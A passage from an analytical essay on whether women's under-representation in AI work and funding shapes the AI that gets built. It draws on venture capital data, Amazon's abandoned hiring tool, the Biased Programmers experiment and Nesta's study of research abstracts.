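This means lower confidence isn't needed as an explanation, but it does not prove that motherhood is the cause. The researchers compared groups, not individual mothers and childless women. A similar age pattern could appear if managers began to pass over women in their thirties for the most instructive projects, whether or not those women had children. The data also come from a single point in time, so some of the difference between younger and older women may be generational. The data cover graduates in general,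 and machine learning and AI were not among the most common skills on profiles in 2019, so the balance of causes may differ for AI specialists.

Dorn and colleagues estimated pay mainly from job title, employer and location, and found that women held jobs paying about 20% less than men's. Differences in listed skills accounted for between 49% and 60% of that gap, depending on the statistical method, while detailed measures of education and experience accounted for 36% to 44%. These are statistical associations and don't establish cause. Men may get better jobs because they have more skills, or gain more skills because they got better jobs. Dorn and colleagues accept that discrimination could cause the skill gap itself, if it keeps women from training and from work that builds skills.

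## Whether the workforce shapes the AI that gets built

Unequal careers leave women with less pay and status, whatever AI companies produce. Wajcman and Young argue that the shortage of women also affects the technology. In their Alan Turing Institute report on venture capital, they write that the gender gap leads to social biases in machine learning systems, and that this can become a harmful feedback loop.

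### Mutual shaping

Mutual shaping is the thesis that gender relations and technology influence each other. Wajcman developed it in the 2004 book *TechnoFeminism*, with examples from reproductive technology and automation. In *Feminist theories of technology* (2009), Wajcman presents it as a way to avoid two simpler views: technological determinism, which holds that technology follows its own course and society adapts, and gender essentialism, which holds that women and men have fixed natures.

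The makeup of a workforce can affect the AI it builds, which can then change who stays. At an imaginary company, engineers, few of whom look after children, write software that changes staff shifts at short notice. Employees who do most of the childcare at home, more often women, struggle with the new shifts, and some resign. Even fewer of the people planning the next version then know why short notice is a problem.

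Wajcman, Young and Anna FitzMaurice apply the idea to AI in UN Women's *The digital revolution* (2020), where they describe women's underrepresentation in technical fields as part of a feedback loop that amplifies gender bias in AI. Vargas-Solar (2025) makes much the same argument. Laid out in steps, it has four premises:

1. Women are scarce where people make design decisions.
2. Designers' assumptions affect which problems they tackle, what data they use and what they test.
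3. Those assumptions differ with social position.
4. Biased systems reinforce the inequality that produced them.

The loop requires all four. Without the last, a mostly male workforce could still build biased products, but those products would not help keep the workforce mostly male.

### Who makes the decisions

Women's low share of AI engineering jobs supports the claim that few of the people making design decisions are women. But engineers often have little say in what a company builds. Managers set the goals and investors choose which companies to fund, so the makeup of the technical staff may matter less than it seems.

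Women are scarce among managers and investors too. The Alan Turing Institute counted the women and men among partners and other decision-makers at UK venture capital firms that invested in UK AI startups between 2012 and 2022.

| Decision-makers at the firm | Proportion of firms | Proportion of AI capital invested |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 24.5% | 16.1% |
| More than 80% men, but not all | 32.4% | 32.3% |
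| Smaller male majority | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Equal numbers | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Majority women | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Men were the majority of decision-makers at 95.5% of the firms, and these firms invested 96.6% of the capital. However, just over half the capital came from firms where women made up at least a fifth of the decision-makers. A count of partners can't show whose opinion prevailed.

The figures for founders are starker. All-female teams received only 0.3% of the capital and raised an average of £1.3 million per deal, compared with £8.6 million for all-male teams. Yet the report's totals imply an average of about £9.6 million for teams with both women and men, more than for all-male teams. A few very large deals could explain that, but it suggests that investors were not simply avoiding companies with a female founder.

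The project's second report, published in March 2024, covers AI software companies. Women-led startups had received 0.7% of the venture capital invested in such companies since 2010, or about £73 million, according to UKTN's *AI funding boom leaving female founders behind, report finds*. In the first report, all-female teams received 0.4% of AI software funding, or about £150 million. The rise from 0.4% to 0.7% is not evidence of progress, because the reports evidently count different things. Total AI software investment is £35 billion in the first report, while the second implies only about £10 billion over a longer period.

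These figures show who controls the money and who receives it, but they don't show that women would have built different products. The Alan Turing Institute says investors have a disproportionate influence on the products of the companies they back. This is plausible, but the report measures deals and capital, not products. Young told Euronews (2023) that unequal funding could perpetuate bias in AI tools, and speculated more openly in a statement quoted by Startups Magazine: "One can only imagine what technical products and services might have been invented". Better evidence would come from comparing startups in the same line of business, for instance by testing whether hiring tools from mixed teams make fewer errors about women than those from all-male teams.

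Policies that get companies to hire many more women as junior engineers may do little to change what those companies build if managers and investors make the important decisions.

### Staff or training data

A machine learning system finds patterns in data, so the data may matter more than the people who write the code. On this view, a system's fairness depends on its data, whether the team that builds it is mixed or all male. Data2X's *Gender Data and Equitable AI* (2025) recommends audits for gender bias, standard documentation for datasets and more inclusive training data, all of which a company could adopt without changing who works there.

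The usual reply is that people choose the data, decide what the system should predict, and notice or fail to notice what is missing. Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool is a hard case because it seems to support both sides.

A team at Amazon began building software to review job applicants' CVs in 2014. Dastin reported this for Reuters in *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool that Showed Bias Against Women* (2018), based on interviews with five people familiar with the project. The software gave each candidate one to five stars. It had learned from ten years of CVs sent to the company, mostly by men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). By 2015, Amazon had realised that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

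The software marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's college or society, and favoured masculine language, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Amazon edited it to treat such terms as neutral, but could not be sure it would not discriminate in other ways, and gave up the project by early 2017. Arab News (2018), which carried the Reuters story, adds that the results were almost random by then. The tool might therefore have failed even without the bias.

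Given the same CVs and the same goal, a team of women would probably have produced similar scores, since the software would have found the same patterns. But a different team might have chosen another goal. Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied to a company, and it hired 10% of each group, or 90 men and 10 women. Knowing an applicant's sex would not help software predict whether that applicant will be hired, because the rates are equal, though the software may be less accurate for women if it was trained on fewer of their CVs. Software that looks for CVs resembling those of past employees will favour men, because 90% of those employees were men.

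A shortage of women in the data does not by itself explain why software would mark women down. Either past recruiters favoured men or the designers rewarded resemblance to past employees, and the reports about Amazon fit both explanations. The designers control what the software rewards, so who was on the team could have mattered there. A different team might also have noticed the problem sooner, though Amazon's own specialists found it within about a year. The case shows how data can carry bias into a product, but not whether having more women on the team would have prevented it, because there was no second team for comparison.

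Data on past hiring can also help to reduce bias. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill argues that an algorithm can remove human bias from its training data if the human decisions were inconsistent enough. Recruiters must sometimes let through the kind of candidate they usually reject for the algorithm to learn how well those candidates do. In a field experiment on hiring for white-collar jobs, candidates chosen with machine learning were 14% more likely to pass interviews and receive an offer. Many of the candidates behind this result were from non-traditional backgrounds.

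### A direct test

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, compared the effects of staff and data. About 400 machine learning engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's mathematics scores from details on a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a university training course, and the rest were freelancers. The experiment ran from 2019 to early 2020, according to the schedule Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered, so it predates today's AI coding tools.

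The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. Three groups received biased data, a "dataset of convenience". According to another abstract of *Biased Programmers?*, this dataset over-represented people commonly expected to be good at mathematics.

| What the engineers received | Result |
|---|---|
| Biased data | Baseline for comparison |
| Representative data | Less biased predictions, and engineers worked longer |
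| Biased data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mainly because they varied less |
| Biased data, the reminder and a plain guide to correcting skewed samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it |

Each algorithm then predicted scores for 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. To test for discrimination directly, they also gave the algorithms pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

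Cowgill and colleagues concluded that biased training data caused most of the bias. This strongly supports the view that data matter more than staff, at least for this task. However, about a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers, who put in more effort and responded more to incentives when their data were good. Cowgill and colleagues also chose the problem, the data and the test, so the engineers could not influence the decisions through which, Wajcman and Young argue, designers' assumptions have much of their effect.

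### Whether women build different systems

The number of women in the workforce can shape the AI that gets built only if women bring different assumptions to the work. This can sound like a claim that all women think alike, which Wajcman has long rejected. In *From women and technology to gendered technoscience* (2007), she describes the relationship between gender and technology as fluid, and argues that feminist politics, rather than technology itself, is the key to equality.

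The better version of the premise is about experience. An engineer who lost out on a promotion after maternity leave may think to check how a hiring tool treats career gaps. A man who took a long paternity leave might think of it too, and a woman without children might not. This version requires only that women be more likely than men to have the relevant experience.

This answers the charge of essentialism, but it also makes the number of women on a team a less reliable guide to what the team will build. Race, class and parenthood may matter as much as gender, and women who took the same courses and answer to the same managers as their male colleagues may come to share those colleagues' assumptions. Wajcman and Young argue in their 2023 chapter that having more women is not enough unless the culture and politics of technology companies also change radically.

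Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased algorithms. This counts against the simplest form of the premise, that adding women to a team makes its code fairer. It is weaker evidence against a modest effect, because women were 29% of the engineers, or roughly 30 in each group, and the four-page summary of the results gives no effect sizes or margins of error.

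The researchers did find a difference in the errors. Two men were more likely to make similar errors than a man and a woman, so averaging the predictions of a mixed pair gave better results. If the errors of two engineers have the same variance σ², a measure of how widely they scatter, and correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

If two men's prediction errors had a correlation of 0.5, a figure invented for illustration, averaging their predictions would cut the error variance to 75%. For a mixed pair with a correlation of zero, it would fall to 50%. But averaging does not remove a bias that both engineers share. If both algorithms underestimate women's scores by five points, so does the average. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that mixed teams improve accuracy than that they improve fairness.

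Women might also affect AI by choosing different problems. Nesta's *Gender Diversity in AI Research* compared the abstracts of papers with and without a woman among the authors. The researchers collected papers from an online repository in March 2019, identified 74,407 as AI research and inferred the authors' gender from their names. Women were 13.8% of the authors, and 25.4% of the AI papers had at least one female author. The researchers then represented each abstract's vocabulary as a set of numbers and measured how similar the abstracts were within the same country, year and field.

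In machine learning and in research on AI's social effects, papers with a female co-author were generally more similar to each other than to papers by men alone. The differences were statistically significant in Canada, the US and the UK in 2012 and 2015. In the UK research on social effects, the prominent terms in papers with a female co-author included "fairness", "health" and "gender".

This fits the idea that women bring different concerns to research, but team size could explain some of it. If 14% of authors are women and teams form at random, about 26% of two-person teams will include a woman, compared with about 60% of six-person teams. Papers with a female co-author will therefore tend to come from larger teams, which may work on more applied subjects, and the comparison did not adjust for team size. Women may also join projects on fairness that would have gone ahead without them.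 Even if women change the research agenda, that does not show that companies' products change as a result. In *Reflections on gender and technology studies*, Wajcman argued that researchers had neglected the study of design, which they need in order to show how gender enters technology.

### From products back to the workforce

The last premise is that biased systems reinforce the inequality that produced them, which completes the cycle. In *When AI Met Gender*, a 2026 report from King's College London, Seo and Chung describe a similar cycle, in which AI absorbs gender bias from existing data and can amplify it. They add that women are largely absent from decisions about which tasks to automate. Their report offers a theoretical framework, so it explains how such a cycle could work more than it measures one.

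A hiring tool is the clearest candidate because it can directly affect who enters the field. Suppose that women are 30% of applicants, and that a tool selects them at *k* times the rate at which it selects men. Women's share of hires is then

0.3*k* / (0.3*k* + 0.7).

If *k* is 0.8, women are 25.5% of hires. If the company trains new versions on recent hires and *k* does not change, the share stays at 25.5%, so the tool preserves the inequality without making it worse. If having fewer women in the data lowers *k* to 0.7 and then 0.6, women's share falls to 23.1% and then 20.5%, so the tool amplifies the inequality. Amazon abandoned its tool while it was still experimental, so the case does not show either pattern over successive rounds of hiring.

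Many biased systems have no such direct effect on the workforce. A medical tool that works badly for women could do great harm without changing how many women become engineers. Companies can also correct a system before it does lasting damage, and Data2X notes that AI could help to counteract gender inequality. But correction depends on someone looking for the problem, and Amazon's experience suggests that removing one form of bias may leave others. Even so, the premise is more convincing for systems used in hiring, promotion and training than for AI in general.

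A less direct link between the workforce and the AI that gets built involves women's use of AI and their sense of whom it is for. The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 5,000 US adults. Both women and men said men's needs and perspectives were better represented in AI development and in the content AI generates. Women were also more likely to say they had never used AI, although desktop browsing data showed no statistically significant difference. If women conclude that AI is not for them, fewer may choose to work in it.

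But the survey measures perceptions, which may come from sources other than the products, such as news coverage. In the Shorenstein Center's sample of news articles, men's names appeared in AI headlines 14.6 times as often as women's. Employed women were also less likely than men to report AI training, mentorship or encouragement at work, all of which were associated with greater AI use among both sexes. Some of the gap in use may therefore reflect how employers treat women, and better-designed AI would not close that part.

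### What the recommendations depend on

Not all of the project's policy recommendations depend on the full argument. The first four in the table come from Wajcman and Young's 2021 slides. The proposal for outside accountability comes from the UN Women paper, which applies it to automated decisions in welfare services. The last two come from the venture capital reports.

| Recommendation | Premise on which it depends |
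|---|---|
| Technology companies should report more on diversity | Women are scarce where people make design decisions |
| Companies should give women and men equal access to well-paid jobs and careers | Women are scarce where people make design decisions |
| Companies should require gender-sensitive design | Designers' assumptions affect the system |
| Countries should include women and marginalised groups in AI design | Assumptions differ with social position |
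| Governments should set up outside accountability for automated decisions | Biased systems reinforce inequality |
| Government and investors should reserve capital for women and under-represented founders | Assumptions differ with social position, if the aim is better AI |
| Investors should report how their decisions affect equality, including the types of AI they fund | Investors' decisions affect what companies build |

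Equal access to jobs has the firmest support, because fairness would require it even if women and men built identical products. The UK government's Women in Tech Taskforce calls women's participation a matter of principle and good economics, as well as a way to make technology work for everyone. Gender-sensitive design also has fairly good support, because a team of any makeup can check its data and test its system on women. The weak response to the reminder and the guide in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment suggests that companies would have to require those checks rather than just recommend them.

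Reserving capital for under-represented groups is more contentious. The second venture capital report proposes AI funds that invest only in these groups, according to ITPro's *Four ways the UK can support female-founded AI startups*. It also suggests that when pension money goes to venture capital firms, the government could require a minimum share to go to diverse fund managers. If investors have overlooked good companies because women founded them, both fairness and economic growth could justify such measures. The claim that they would also produce less biased AI depends on whether women and men build different AI, which is the least tested part of the argument. If investors reported what types of AI they fund, as the first report recommends, researchers could at least begin to compare what women and men build with funding.
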